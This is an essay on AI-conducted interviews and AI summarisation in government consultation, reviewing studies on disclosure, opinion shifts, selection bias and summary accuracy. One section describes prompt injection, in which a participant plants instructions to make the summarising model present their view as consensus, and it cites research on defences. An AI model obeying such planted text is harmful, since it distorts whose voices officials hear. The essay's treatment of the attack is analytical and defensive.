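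Governments do not always use tidy data either. In a 2024 OECD survey, 23 of 31 governments collected data on their performance targets, but only 16 used the data in making decisions. The OECD is enthusiastic about many uses of AI in *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, which draws on 50 cases from 22 countries. But it reports that researchers generally agree AI tools cannot fix the disconnect between public participation and actual decisions, which it attributes partly to a lack of political will.

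### When officials misjudge the public

This argument assumes that officials broadly know what people want, but often they do not. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, Broockman and Skovron (2018) compared what 3,765 American politicians believed their constituents thought about nine issues with what those constituents actually thought. State-level politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies. On some of these issues, a legislator trying to follow public opinion would have voted against it by mistake.

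Correcting such mistakes can change votes. In 2008, New Mexico's legislature held a special summer session on the governor's spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed 10,690 residents about the proposals and gave a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents. Because the results were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that the information made the difference. Both groups faced the same elections, and nobody had organised the residents or threatened the legislators.

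A later attempt to correct legislators' perceptions of public opinion failed. Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, invited 2,346 legislators to view a dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Despite considerable effort to reach them, only 11 percent opened it in the first experiment and 2.3 percent in the second. Those who opened it were no more accurate about those opinions than those who did not.

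The two results are compatible. The New Mexico legislators received a few figures about their own district, on proposals they were about to vote on. Kalla and Porter's legislators had to look up general survey data that wasn't tied to a particular decision. A commissioning body that puts ten thousand AI interviews on a searchable website is repeating the conditions of the second experiment. It would do better to send each council member a page on what people in her ward said about next week's vote. However, the New Mexico experiment covered only one legislature in one session, and no comparable experiment has tested whether officials respond to AI interviews.

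Whether politicians look at such information also depends on their incentives. In *Listening to the people*, a study of Belgian members of parliament and American local legislators, those who expected voters to notice their actions and hold them to account talked to citizens more often and spent more time finding out what the public wanted. This held even after accounting for how safe their seats were. The causation could partly run the other way, since politicians who often talk to voters may come to feel watched. But the finding suggests that the officials who most need the interviews will be the least likely to read them.

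Politicians who learn what voters think sometimes change their own minds. In a survey experiment by Sevenans, a political scientist at the University of Antwerp, Belgian members of parliament adjusted their positions when they learned that most of their own voters disagreed. Others may decide that the voters are mistaken. CORDIS's *How politicians evaluate public opinion* describes a project that has interviewed 1,185 politicians in thirteen countries to learn when they take public opinion seriously and when they discount it. The researchers have been preparing questions for the next round about how politicians judge the arguments people give for their opinions. The answers will matter for AI interviews because reasons are the main thing an interview adds to a poll.

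The transit agency could find out with little effort whether its board lacks information or a reason to act. Before the interviews begin, each board member would write down how many residents she expects to want the late buses back, and why. If the members guess far too low, they can learn something from the interviews. If they guess correctly and still vote to keep the cut, another three thousand interviews will not get the service restored.

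## What people tell an AI interviewer, and how the interview changes it

A transit board that wanted to act on 3,000 interviews would still have to decide how much to trust them. Supporters expect people to say more to an AI interviewer than they would write on a form, and to be more honest because no human is judging them. Critics suspect that the interview itself gives people ideas they didn't have before. In the experiments so far, people have nearly always said more. It is less clear that they were more honest, and in one large experiment the interview changed the opinions people reported afterward.

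### Where the extra words come from

In Guven and colleagues' experiment with 41 students, the AI interviewer drew out more text than the human interviewers, mainly because it was faster. The students described one occasion when they got help with their studies and another when they needed help but did not ask for it. They knew whether a person or a model was questioning them. The model took about 3 seconds to produce its next question, while the humans took 39, so in interviews of roughly equal length the model asked 31 questions on average and the humans asked 14. Answers to the model were shorter (112 characters, compared with 150 for the humans), but with so few students that difference could be due to chance.

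The researchers' settings also affected how long the interviews ran. Their guide allowed up to 44 questions, and seven of the twenty AI interviews reached that limit. A commissioning body can get longer transcripts by allowing more follow-up questions, so length is a poor measure of how much people had to say.

In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what a probe adds. They asked about 1,800 American adults about the country's most important problem, the economy, their news sources and their jobs. A third answered an ordinary questionnaire. For another third, a chatbot sorted each open answer into a category and asked whether it had understood correctly. For the rest, the chatbot could ask one follow-up per question, such as which aspect of inflation mattered most.

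When the chatbot asked a follow-up question, people were much more likely to give specifics and reasons. But their answers did not become more relevant or complete, and the words they added were mostly words other participants had also used. So a single follow-up seems to have helped people explain what they meant more than it helped them raise new points. The chatbot ran on a model from the GPT-3 family, and current models might do better.

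The follow-ups lengthened the average chat from three minutes to six, and two to three percent more people dropped out at the first question. Those who stayed rated the survey slightly less easy and satisfying, by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

When the chatbot sorted people's reasons for their view of the economy and checked its coding with them, 81 percent of participants accepted it, but human coders agreed with it only 72 percent of the time. Some of that gap may be the coders' mistake, since people know what they meant better than a coder does. But participants chose "none of the above" less than 5 percent of the time, whereas the coders thought it the right label for 10 to 40 percent of answers, depending on the question. Barari and colleagues conclude that people tend to say yes to a label even when it does not fit. Anthropic's interviewees had no chance to correct Claude's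 coding, and this finding suggests that showing people their category and asking "Is that right?" will catch only some errors, because many people will say yes anyway. Barari and colleagues suggest offering several categories to choose from instead.

Wuttke and colleagues' interviews about migration give better evidence that people can raise their own concerns. The interviewer started with a broad question rather than a list of issues. People talked about government failure, social cohesion and border control more often than about threats to German culture, a subject researchers have studied heavily. Supporters of the far-right AfD devoted 1 percent of what they said to humanitarian concerns, compared with 12 percent for supporters of the left-wing party Die Linke.

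In every party's group, about half of what people said in the transcripts was unsupported claims and judgements. Around a tenth was anecdote, and less than 2 percent was statistics. An official reading such interviews would learn what people believe and which subjects they connect with those beliefs, but would rarely find facts to check.

Most of Wuttke and colleagues' participants said the conversation captured their views much better than the standard survey they filled in afterwards. Yet many would rather have the standard survey next time, especially if they had typed their answers. Typing is hard work, and typed replies grew shorter after about the tenth exchange. People who spoke produced twice as many words, an average of 609 compared with 300 for those who typed.

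Voice interviews drove many participants away, although they seem a natural option for people who find writing difficult. Most of the dropouts came from the group that had to speak, and people who could choose overwhelmingly chose to type. Those who chose to speak liked the AI interview best. Of the 1,039 people assigned to an interview, only 571 remained in the analysis. About a quarter were lost because the researchers could not match their interview to their survey, and others gave up. The favourable ratings therefore come from people who finished.

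### The Ohio State experiment

Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, tested whether an AI interview changes what people think, or at least what they report. In December 2024, a month after the US presidential election, they recruited 2,243 American adults from a paid online panel. They asked whether undocumented immigrants should have a way to stay legally "if certain requirements are met", and whether higher tariffs would be good or bad for the country. The closed version of each question had seven possible answers.

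The researchers divided the participants at random into five groups:

| Group | What participants did on each issue |
|---|---|
| Closed only | Answered the closed question |
| Closed, then fixed question | Answered the closed question, then typed a reply to "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" |
| Closed, then AI | Answered the closed question, then discussed it with the AI interviewer |
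| AI, then closed | Discussed the issue with the AI interviewer, then answered the closed question |
| AI only | Discussed the issue with the AI interviewer |

After some questions about personality and politics, participants answered the closed questions again, so the researchers could see who had changed their minds within a few minutes.

The AI interviewer had instructions to find out why people held their opinions, assess whether they were open to counter-arguments, ask at most three follow-ups and avoid leading questions. Compared with the fixed "why" question, it drew out 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs, more than doubling the length of people's answers. It also drew out 0.75 more reasons per person on immigration and 0.63 more on tariffs. Interviews took longer for the same $3 payment, with a median of about 14 minutes when the AI came first, compared with 6 or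 7 minutes for the closed questions alone. Satisfaction still barely differed, and some participants welcomed a break from what they called "bubble hell".

People who talked to the AI before answering the closed question were more favourable to letting undocumented immigrants stay than people who answered it first, by an average of 0.35 points on the seven-point scale. A difference of that size would appear if about a third of them had moved one step, say from "somewhat agree" to "agree". Austin and colleagues found no such shift on tariffs.

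People who were interviewed after answering the closed question were more likely to change their answer the second time. The share who did so was 13 percentage points higher than in the closed-only group on immigration and 8 points higher on tariffs. The fixed "why" question had a smaller effect, raising the share by 6 points on immigration and 3 points on tariffs, though the increase on tariffs could be due to chance.

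After a follow-up interview, answers moved towards the ends of the scale by an average of 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs, compared with the closed-only group. The immigration shift is equivalent to about six people in a hundred moving one step further from the middle. Answers on immigration moved almost as far, 0.057 points, among people who had only typed a reply to the fixed question, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Much of the shift may therefore come from having to justify an answer, whether or not an AI asks for the justification. *IDEA at The Ohio State University's AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions (2025)*, the university's summary, presents the shift as an effect of talking to the AI.

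The AI interviewer is unlikely to have caused the shift on immigration by openly persuading people. It broke its instructions in about half the interviews, but over 95 percent of those lapses involved asking two questions at once, and a little over 60 percent of people answered both. The researchers also used a language model to find interviews in which the interviewer corrected people or pushed back against their views. The model flagged about 6 percent of interviews for corrections and 5 percent for pushback, and many of the pushback cases were requests for an example. Subtler steering is harder to rule out, partly because a model built on the same assumptions as the interviewer might miss it.

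The shift also did not clearly depend on who the participants were. Austin and colleagues made 588 comparisons between groups of participants, by party, age, personality and other traits, and found 22 apparent differences, fewer than the roughly 29 that chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold.

### Which answer counts?

Suppose the transit agency polls two random groups of residents about restoring the late buses, and each person in the second group first discusses the idea with an AI interviewer. If support is higher in the second group, which figure should the agency give the board?

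Many survey researchers think people form an answer when they hear a question, rather than reporting an opinion they already hold. If so, the two figures on late buses can differ without one being the public's true opinion and the other an error. In a standard account that Austin and colleagues use, a person interprets the question, recalls things that bear on it, weighs them up and chooses an answer. The political scientist John Zaller, whose work they cite, argued that people base their answer on whatever considerations are easiest to recall at that moment. A resident who has just read about the council's budget may think of the cost, while one who has just waited in the rain may think of the late bus.

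On this account, people answer a closed question using whatever considerations come to mind first, while an interview leads them to think of more before they answer. Neither method records an opinion people already held, because many had not formed one. Austin and colleagues conclude that researchers have "no clear answer about which constitutes a 'true' attitude".

There is a good case for preferring the later answer. Political theorists such as Robert Goodin have written about "deliberation within", the thinking people do when they consider different sides of a question by themselves. The immigration question calls for this because it mentions "certain requirements" without naming any. People seeing it for the first time have to guess what they are, and some will imagine very lax ones. In the interviews, many supporters named their own conditions, such as a clean criminal record. If they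 then answered the closed question with those conditions in mind, they knew better what they were agreeing to. This could also explain why opinions on tariffs did not shift, since that question left no requirements unspecified. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits both results.

The opposite view is that interviews produce opinions people would not otherwise have held. Someone who has told an interviewer that they support tariffs may then look for reasons they were right. Among people who favoured tariffs, those who answered the closed question first were more likely to talk about domestic production, while those who started with the interview were more likely to talk about protecting jobs. An official would get a different idea of why people favoured tariffs depending on which set of transcripts they read. People who have been interviewed also no longer resemble the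 much larger number of voters who haven't.

Austin and colleagues measured the changes within a single short survey, so they cannot tell whether people kept their new views afterward. The shift would look more like reflection if it lasted and people stood by it when they saw both of their answers, and more like an effect of the conversation if it vanished overnight.

Whether to ask the closed question before or after the interview depends on what the figure is for. A party trying to predict next month's referendum wants to know how people will answer without an interviewer to help them think. An agency designing a bus timetable has more use for considered answers, provided that it does not publish them as what "the public" thinks. The agency could also abuse the difference by running a small pilot and choosing the order that gave the more convenient number. Few readers of its report would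 think to ask about the order.

This problem affects other studies too. Wuttke and colleagues always gave the standard survey after the interview, and they acknowledge people completed it with the conversation fresh in their minds. Their finding that supporters of different parties thought about migration in different ways comes from the interviews, so it does not depend on that order. But their scores for how strongly each party's supporters wanted to restrict immigration might have been different if people had taken the survey first.

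### Do people tell a machine more?

Long before language models could conduct interviews, researchers had found that people were willing to confide in a computer. In *It's only a computer*, Gale Lucas and her colleagues at the University of Southern California described health interviews conducted by an animated character on a screen. Software ran the character in some interviews, and people controlled it in others. Whichever was true, the researchers told some participants that the character was automated and others that a human controlled it. They recruited 239 adults, according to Hatmaker in *Study shows you're more honest with a virtual doctor*.

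People who believed they were talking to a computer reported being less reluctant to disclose things about themselves and trying less hard to make a good impression. Whether humans were really in control affected only how easy people found the system to use. According to MD+DI, a medical technology magazine, one participant complained of the observers, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there."

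The researchers varied what people believed separately from what was true, so this is strong evidence that the belief made the difference. The study took place in a laboratory and concerned health, where embarrassment is the main reason people hold back. Even so, it has encouraged hopes that AI interviewers will help with other sensitive subjects. The review *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025) lists money and sexuality among the topics suited to AI interviewers, because people may give a human interviewer answers that sound respectable.

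People's own reports are less striking. In *AI Telephone Surveying (2025)*, most participants in two surveys that covered crime, violence and personal finances said they were at least as comfortable with an AI interviewer as with a human. But nobody in the first survey and only six people in the second said they were more comfortable with the AI. This suggests that most people did not mind the AI, but it doesn't show that they would confide in it. People can disclose more without feeling more comfortable, though, and Lucas's participants did not have to compare the two kinds of interviewer.

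Interviewees can also disclose more than is good for them. *Disclose with Care* (2026) reports an experiment in which 188 people discussed a sensitive topic with a chatbot, and many shared more personal information than they needed to. The researchers let some participants edit their transcripts at the end, either alone or with help from an AI. Those who had the AI's help left in fewer identifying details, and the quality of the data did not suffer. Anthropic's interviewees did not have this option, including two whom its interviewer had asked about their ADHD.

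People may also find it easier to skip a question when a machine asks it. Guven and colleagues gave every student a button for skipping questions. Five of the 20 students in AI interviews pressed it, 22 times in all, and none of the 21 students in human interviews did. Refusing a machine may feel less rude than refusing a person. The researchers also suggest that students may have treated the AI interview more like a survey, or grown tired of repetitive probes. With only five students skipping questions, they could not tell these explanations apart. If the first explanation is right, people give human interviewers some answers they would rather keep to themselves.

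### When the government is listening

Embarrassment is only one reason to hide an opinion. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran described preference falsification, in which people misstate their views because of who may be listening. In Kuran's account, someone deciding what to say considers whether it might affect the outcome, how good it would feel to speak her mind, and how others will reward or punish her. If the punishment is likely enough, she will praise a policy she hates, and listeners will overestimate its support.

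When software replaces a human interviewer, people no longer face the disapproval of the person asking. They may still be punished by someone who reads the transcript later, and that risk can grow because the record is more complete. A human interviewer might write down half a sentence of a complaint and forget the rest, while an AI interviewer keeps every word in a form that anyone with access can search. Suppose the city runs both the buses and the hospital where the cleaner works. She might complain to the software about taxi fares but leave out that her supervisor refuses to change her shifts.

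People can be afraid to answer honestly even in a web survey, which also has no human interviewer. In *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg surveyed people in China online. They asked some of them directly whether they supported the government. Others saw a list of statements, either with or without one about the government, and reported only how many they agreed with. This concealed each person's view but let the researchers estimate overall support by comparing the two lists. Support was about 25 percentage points lower with this method than when people were asked directly. An AI interview doesn't conceal people's views in a comparable way, because it asks them to explain themselves at length.

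Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* quotes Lucas and her colleagues, who thought people opened up because of "the sense that no one is observing or judging". This is a problem for a government that wants its interviews to count as voice, because voice needs a listener with the power to respond. The more firmly the cleaner believes that officials will read her answers, the more reason she has to be careful. If she thinks nobody will read them, she may be completely honest, but she may also wonder why she should take part.

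The closest test compared what soldiers reported on their official health form, on an anonymous version of it and to an animated interviewer. The official form goes into their military records, and signs of post-traumatic stress can affect their later postings and security clearances. Chief Healthcare Executive, a trade publication, reports that the soldiers mentioned more symptoms to the interviewer than on either form. Service members also mentioned more symptoms to the interviewer in a larger study, which had 132 participants and used only the anonymous form and the interview.

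The anonymous form already removed the danger to a soldier's career, so something else must explain why people told the interviewer more. The researchers had expected a conversation to combine privacy with some of the comfort of human company. But a spoken interview also differs from a form in its questions and in the time people have to remember. Learning what soldiers would tell the army itself would require an interview whose transcript went into their records.

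The political experiments can't answer this question either. Austin and colleagues' participants earned $3 from university researchers who had no power over them, so they didn't risk losing a job or a permit over what they wrote about tariffs. Wuttke and colleagues and Barari and colleagues also used online panels. Such panels are suitable for studying probes and question order, but they leave out the fear that a government's own interviews might cause and the temptation to exaggerate. A resident who thinks the interviews will decide which bus routes survive has a reason to say she takes the late bus every night.

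Kuran argued that people often hide their discontent because they cannot see how many others share it, and that this is why Eastern European regimes that looked secure could collapse so quickly in 1989. When a few people spoke openly, others found it safer to join them. Even if private AI interviews drew honest answers, they would show this discontent only to the government, unless it published the transcripts as Team Mirai does.

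### Who agrees to talk

All these findings concern people who agreed to an interview. In the Ohio State experiment, only ten of the 2,253 people who began the survey dropped out, all before they reached the AI interviewer. The participants were experienced members of a paid panel, and other people may be much harder to recruit.

In *Telephone Surveys Meet Conversational AI*, Lang and Eskenazi (2025) had an AI interviewer telephone people in Peru, mostly university students, on behalf of an organisation whose service they used. The students received a text message the day before, and those who finished could win a pair of headphones. The interviewer made 2,539 calls and completed 131 interviews, or about 5 percent. Inviting people by WhatsApp had a similar completion rate, with 11 interviews from 200 messages.

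Telephone polls with human interviewers also struggle to get people to take part, so the AI may not be the cause. But refusal was much lower in the academic surveys that Verba relied on, at less than a third. Even the people who finished in Peru gave short answers to open questions, typically 13 words, and Lang and Eskenazi judged that the AI probed less deeply than a human interviewer. Payment may partly explain the long answers in paid studies.

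Low participation matters most if those who take part think differently from those who do not. The Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026) helps to show how much this can matter. For this survey, YouGov questioned 51,993 people in the United States aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, around the same time as Anthropic's interviews with volunteer Claude users. Unlike the interviews, the survey included people who never use AI, and its results sound gloomier. While 67 percent of the Claude users viewed AI positively, 64 percent of Americans worried that it would cause job losses, and only 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about its development and use.

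Those figures do not isolate the effect of self-selection, because the two studies differed in almost every other way too. The Claude users lived all over the world and answered in their own words. The Americans chose their top three hopes from a list of 17 and rated how much each of 20 possible harms worried them. Anyone at least "somewhat worried" about a harm counted as worried. More people will tick a worry on a list than will think of it unprompted, so the survey would probably produce higher numbers even if the two groups felt the same. Anthropic reports that job loss and dependence on AI for thinking were among the top fears in both studies.

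Comparing users and non-users within the survey avoids these differences, since both groups answered the same questions. Among people who used AI at work every day, 54 percent worried about job loss, compared with 70 percent of people who did not use AI at all. Becoming dependent on AI worried 46 percent of daily users at work and 62 percent of people who never used it there. Experience may reassure people, or less worried people may be more willing to use AI. In either case, a study that recruited only daily users at work would have put worry about job loss ten points below the national figure.

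On some subjects, AI users' views are a good guide to the public's. Anthropic looked separately at the 6 percent of Americans who used AI every day both at work and in private life. They were less worried than Americans overall about every harm on the list, but 74 percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, close to the 71 percent of all Americans who did. Only a survey of the wider public could show which findings from users also apply to the public.

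The survey also has a selection problem, because YouGov questions people who have joined its online panel. Weighting can give the sample the right mix of ages, education levels and ethnic groups, but it cannot add people who never go online or would never join a panel. Anthropic's margin of error of 0.6 percentage points covers only random sampling error, so it makes the results look more exact than they are.

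A closed survey also doesn't show why people answer as they do. This one found that non-users worry more than users about losing jobs to AI, but not whether they are thinking of their own work, their children's prospects or something they saw on the news. An AI interviewer could have asked them, but Anthropic invited only Claude users to its interviews.

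## What is kept and lost when thousands of interviews are summarised

A board member would need 500 hours to read the transit agency's 3,000 interviews at ten minutes each. Everyone voting on the late buses will read a short summary instead, so the hospital cleaner's answers can influence the decision only if the summary reflects them in some way.

Supporters of AI consultation expect the technology to help with summarising. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, writes that AI tools can organise thousands of contributions "while preserving minority positions that would otherwise be submerged". To preserve these positions, a summary has to include the reasons people gave and show how common each one was. Language models are good at finding reasons but can be bad at judging how many people gave them.

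### Finding reasons and counting them

Austin and colleagues tried both tasks on the interviews from their Ohio State experiment. They asked a language model to list the major reasons that people on each side gave, and to say how common each reason was. Then they had the model go through the answers one by one and label the reasons in each, so that they could count them. This is one of the model's lists, for people who supported letting undocumented immigrants stay:

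| Reason | Model's estimate of how common it was | Share of supporters who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of a criminal record | Medium | 48.6% |
| Economic contribution | High | 43.7% |
| Moral and ethical considerations | Medium | 30.3% |
| Long-term residence | Medium | 14.1% |
| A simpler and faster legal process | Low | 13.8% |
| Family and humanitarian concerns | High | 13.5% |
| Cultural and workforce diversity | Medium | 6.7% |
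| Security vetting | Low | Label never used |

The model rated family and humanitarian concerns "high" and a simpler legal process "low", though almost equal numbers of people mentioned each. It rated a clean criminal record only "medium", though it was the most common reason, mentioned by nearly half of supporters. Someone drafting a bill from these ratings would have concentrated on keeping families together. The counts suggest that many supporters cared more about allowing people to stay only if they had not committed crimes.

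Austin and colleagues picked this list at random from the many that the model produced. A typical list had seven reasons, but the shortest had one and the longest sixteen. Two officials who gave the same model the same interviews could therefore get different summaries. The researchers did not test why the estimates were so poor. The model may have given a general impression of the interviews, and family separation is a familiar theme in public debate about immigration.

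The model did much better when it labelled one answer at a time. The researchers checked 300 of its labels and found four clearly wrong and sixteen doubtful. They checked only labels the model had assigned, so they would not have noticed reasons it had overlooked, and the true shares may be somewhat higher than those in the table. A commissioning body can avoid the bad estimates by having the model label each interview separately, as Anthropic did, and using ordinary software to count the labels.

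### Do human analysts do better?

Like AI, human analysts make mistakes when they summarise interviews. They usually read some of the responses, draw up a list of themes, and then sort the rest into those themes. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) notes that the department's own guidance recommends basing the list on 100 to 200 responses. In the invented bus case, 41 of the 3,000 people interviewed, including the cleaner, told much the same story. If analysts based their list on 150 interviews, there would be about a one in eight chance that they had read none of those 41.

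Consult, a tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, looks for themes in all the available responses to a public consultation. Officials edit the list of themes, and a language model then labels each response with those that apply. The responses are written answers rather than interviews, but the task is nearly the same. DSIT's *Consult*, the science ministry's official record of the tool, describes many parts of the existing process as prone to human error.

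The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) compares the tool with human reviewers, using a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on reforming health and disability benefits. The 125 reviewers looked at the labels Consult had given to responses to 17 questions and changed any they disagreed with. Two reviewers independently checked each of 17,000 responses, which showed how often people agree with each other. A single reviewer checked each of another 70,738.

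The evaluation measures agreement with a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines precision, the share of Consult's labels that the reviewer accepted, with recall, the share of the reviewer's labels that Consult had found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a reviewer thinks a response mentions late buses and taxi fares, but Consult labelled only the late buses. Precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. The average F1 was 0.816 between Consult and the reviewer, and 0.710 between two reviewers. The Incubator concluded that Consult's labelling was at least as good as a human process.

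That comparison calls for caution because reviewers saw Consult's labels before making up their own minds, and the median response took them 19 seconds. It is easier to leave a plausible label alone than to think of a different one. The Department for Transport's evaluation of CAT, a similar tool, gives an idea of how much this can matter. CAT's F1 score was 0.75 when analysts had labelled the responses without seeing the AI's work, and 0.93 when they started from CAT's labels and corrected them. The two tests used different consultations, so the gap may have other causes too. Seeing the same suggestions should also have made the benefit consultation's paired reviewers agree with each other more often, so people working unaided might agree even less.

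The Incubator's two scores also come from different rounds of the evaluation, and policy experts gave feedback on the themes in between. In one round, on responses submitted through a campaign website, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against the reviewers, slightly below the 0.48 the reviewers scored against each other. In the next round, Consult's score on campaign responses rose to 0.86. A change that large makes it risky to compare Consult's score in one round with people's score in the other.

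Still, CAT generally agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, where the Department for Transport could compare them. An earlier evaluation on regulating cosmetic procedures in Scotland, *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (Makinson and colleagues, 2025), found that Consult and expert reviewers ranked the themes almost identically. An agency that wants to know the most common complaints can reasonably let a model do the labelling.

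How well CAT finds themes in the first place is harder to judge. It found about 75 percent of the themes that human analysts had identified without its help. The shortfall might mean that CAT missed a quarter of what mattered, or that any two analysts would have produced somewhat different lists. The department looked for studies in which separate human teams had listed themes from the same responses, and found none.

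The benefit consultation also gives little assurance about rare complaints. The Incubator found that the reviewers' changes moved a theme by half a place in the ranking on average. But the calculation left out themes that appeared in fewer than 5 percent of responses, because small changes in their numbers could move them a long way. That would exclude a theme that 240 people raised in 5,000 responses to a question, as well as the late buses, which came up in 1.4 percent of the agency's interviews. Reviewers added nearly three times as many labels as they removed, so in their judgement Consult missed themes more often than it wrongly applied them.

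Officials may have less chance to notice such omissions in future. The UK government has said it will soon use Consult on major consultations without officials reading every response, although they will still review the themes and can search the responses. CAT is designed to look for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights". This feature makes sense for interviews, because a problem that affects 41 people may be serious and cheap to fix.

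### Opinions that few people share

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested whether summaries represent people with unusual opinions less well. The researchers collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions, and had five language models summarise them. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions, then rated on a five-point scale how well a summary represented it.

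The researchers could not hire enough people to judge every summary against every opinion, so they trained a small model on these ratings. Given an opinion and a summary, the model predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well represented the person who wrote the opinion would feel. The researchers converted the ratings so that one point on the original five-point scale equals 0.125.

To examine minority opinions, one study collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each person whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. When language models summarised all 1,000 opinions on a question, every model was worse at representing the people who said theirs differed. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs, or about two thirds of a point on the five-point scale, and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models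 in the study differed by 0.07 in overall quality.

People can be wrong about whether others share their views, so the researchers also used software to find the tenth of opinions that least resembled the others. One person thought tariffs would restart conversations about race, and another used AI to help ferment kombucha. Most models represented these opinions less well too, by an average of 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. The two definitions of a minority covered almost entirely different people. The gap nearly vanished for randomly chosen groups of the same size, so group size doesn't explain the result.

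The scores are predictions, and they correlate only moderately with people's actual ratings (about 0.48). The small model could be worse at judging unusual opinions. The language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Some omissions are also appropriate, since a two-page report on AI should leave out unrelated topics such as kombucha. Omissions matter more when they leave out an objection to the policy or a need it wouldn't meet.

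For its national AI strategy, the Canadian government collected more than 64,600 responses from 11,383 people and analysed them with language models, while staff checked the work at several stages. In *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, Mahajan (2026) compared two of the published summaries, each six sentences long, with 5,253 responses about education and about safety and trust. Software turned each response and each summary sentence into numbers representing its meaning. Mahajan scored each response by its similarity to the closest summary sentence, and counted people as excluded if their score was more than one standard deviation below average.

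By that definition, the summaries excluded 16.9 percent of people on education and 15.3 percent on trust. Those totals say little about the summaries, because about 16 percent of any bell-shaped distribution lies more than one standard deviation below average. It is more informative to look at who the excluded people were:

- In a group that distrusted technology and its oversight, Mahajan counted 88 percent as excluded.
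- In a group that criticised the way schools adopt technology, the figure was 79 percent.
- Among people who wrote about skills for the workforce or about building public trust in AI, it was zero.

The summaries kept some criticism. They covered nearly everyone in a group that was sceptical about AI in education, and one sentence reported strong scepticism about AI in general. The coverage measure is also rough, since it counted half of a group who wanted transparency and regulation as excluded even though the summary began with the point that trust depends on transparency. But the worst-covered group on each topic was people who doubted the government's premises, and a ministry planning to promote AI has particular reason to hear from them.

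Mahajan also found that six randomly chosen responses would have resembled the full set 8 to 9 percent more closely than the official summaries did. Part of that advantage may come from style, since members of the public write more like one another than like civil servants. Mahajan offers the comparison only as a diagnostic, not as a replacement for the summaries.

Among the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, Mahajan counted 154 as excluded from both summaries. If exclusion on one topic were unrelated to exclusion on the other, about 54 people would have been excluded from both. Writing style seems to explain some of this difference, because short responses fared worse on both topics. AI interviews might help these people, since an interviewer can ask someone who writes one line to say more.

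### Text written to sway the summary

A summary may give unusual opinions too little weight, and a participant could also try to get extra weight for their own. Someone who knows that a language model will read the transcripts could include an instruction to the model in their answers, such as to describe their view as the consensus. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and an interview app open to anyone with the link is an easy target for it.

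In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) simulated such attacks with data from a British experiment in which AI helped people find common ground. Planted text could amplify some opinions, suppress others or redirect the consensus. Its effect depended on how opinions were divided and on the attacker's rhetoric. Gudiño-Rosero also studied defences, including detecting suspicious text and converting opinions into a structured form before a model combines them. Gudiño-Rosero warns that even without an attacker, anyone who uses AI to speak for a group has to avoid obscuring the differences within it.

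Labelling interviews separately should limit the damage here too. If a model reads one interview at a time, an instruction hidden in an interview can spoil that interview's labels but can't directly affect the others. A model that summarises thousands of interviews together is more exposed.

### Tracing a finding back to the interviews

Team Mirai's summary of its consultation on the size of the Diet reduces more than 36,000 messages to thirteen findings, each citing the interview sessions behind it. A reader who doubts a finding can open a cited session and see what the person said. This would help readers spot distortions like one Mahajan describes in Canada's summary, which reported that people valued critical thinking above narrow technical training. The people whose responses were closest to that sentence wanted the humanities to *replace* training focused on AI.

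Citations are less useful for noticing what is missing. In Canada, about 80 percent of the key phrases in the summaries also appeared in what participants wrote, so a reader who started from the summaries would have found a source for most phrases. But only 13 percent of participants' key phrases on education appeared in the summary, and 18 percent on trust. Mahajan calls this inconsistent with "good-faith compression", which is too harsh, because more than 2,000 phrases could not fit in six sentences. Still, the low percentages show that a check has to start from the responses as well as from the summary. Citations also don't show how common a view is, since a finding can have three links whether three people said it or three hundred.

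Beth Noveck proposed five standards for AI-assisted listening in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published in August 2026. She argues that governments can increasingly afford to listen, and that the difficulty is now knowing how to do it well. In her view, a good process should:

- be faithful to what people said
- preserve the variety of their views and their disagreements
- let readers trace claims back to the evidence
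- let the people it represents contest it
- connect what they said to decisions that matter.

Team Mirai's summary does best on tracing, and its citations make its faithfulness easy to check. It is harder to tell from thirteen findings whether the summary preserves disagreement. But an opponent of the bill can search the published sessions for an argument that was left out, and a newspaper could have another model label all the sessions and publish the counts. Publishing the sessions is therefore more useful than providing citations alone, though a government agency might be unwilling to risk people's privacy by doing so.

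Publication also helps people contest the summary, but only if they are willing to go through the sessions and argue in public. Dembrane, a company that makes software for analysing group conversations, gives participants a more direct way by letting them correct the AI's reading of what they said. The cleaner might see that the software had filed her under "satisfied with daytime service" and change it to "needs late buses". As Barari and colleagues recommend, she should be able to choose from several labels rather than just approve one. But her correction would fix only her own entry. If the agency then dropped every theme below 5 percent, the summary would leave out the late buses, and she would need to see a draft to object.

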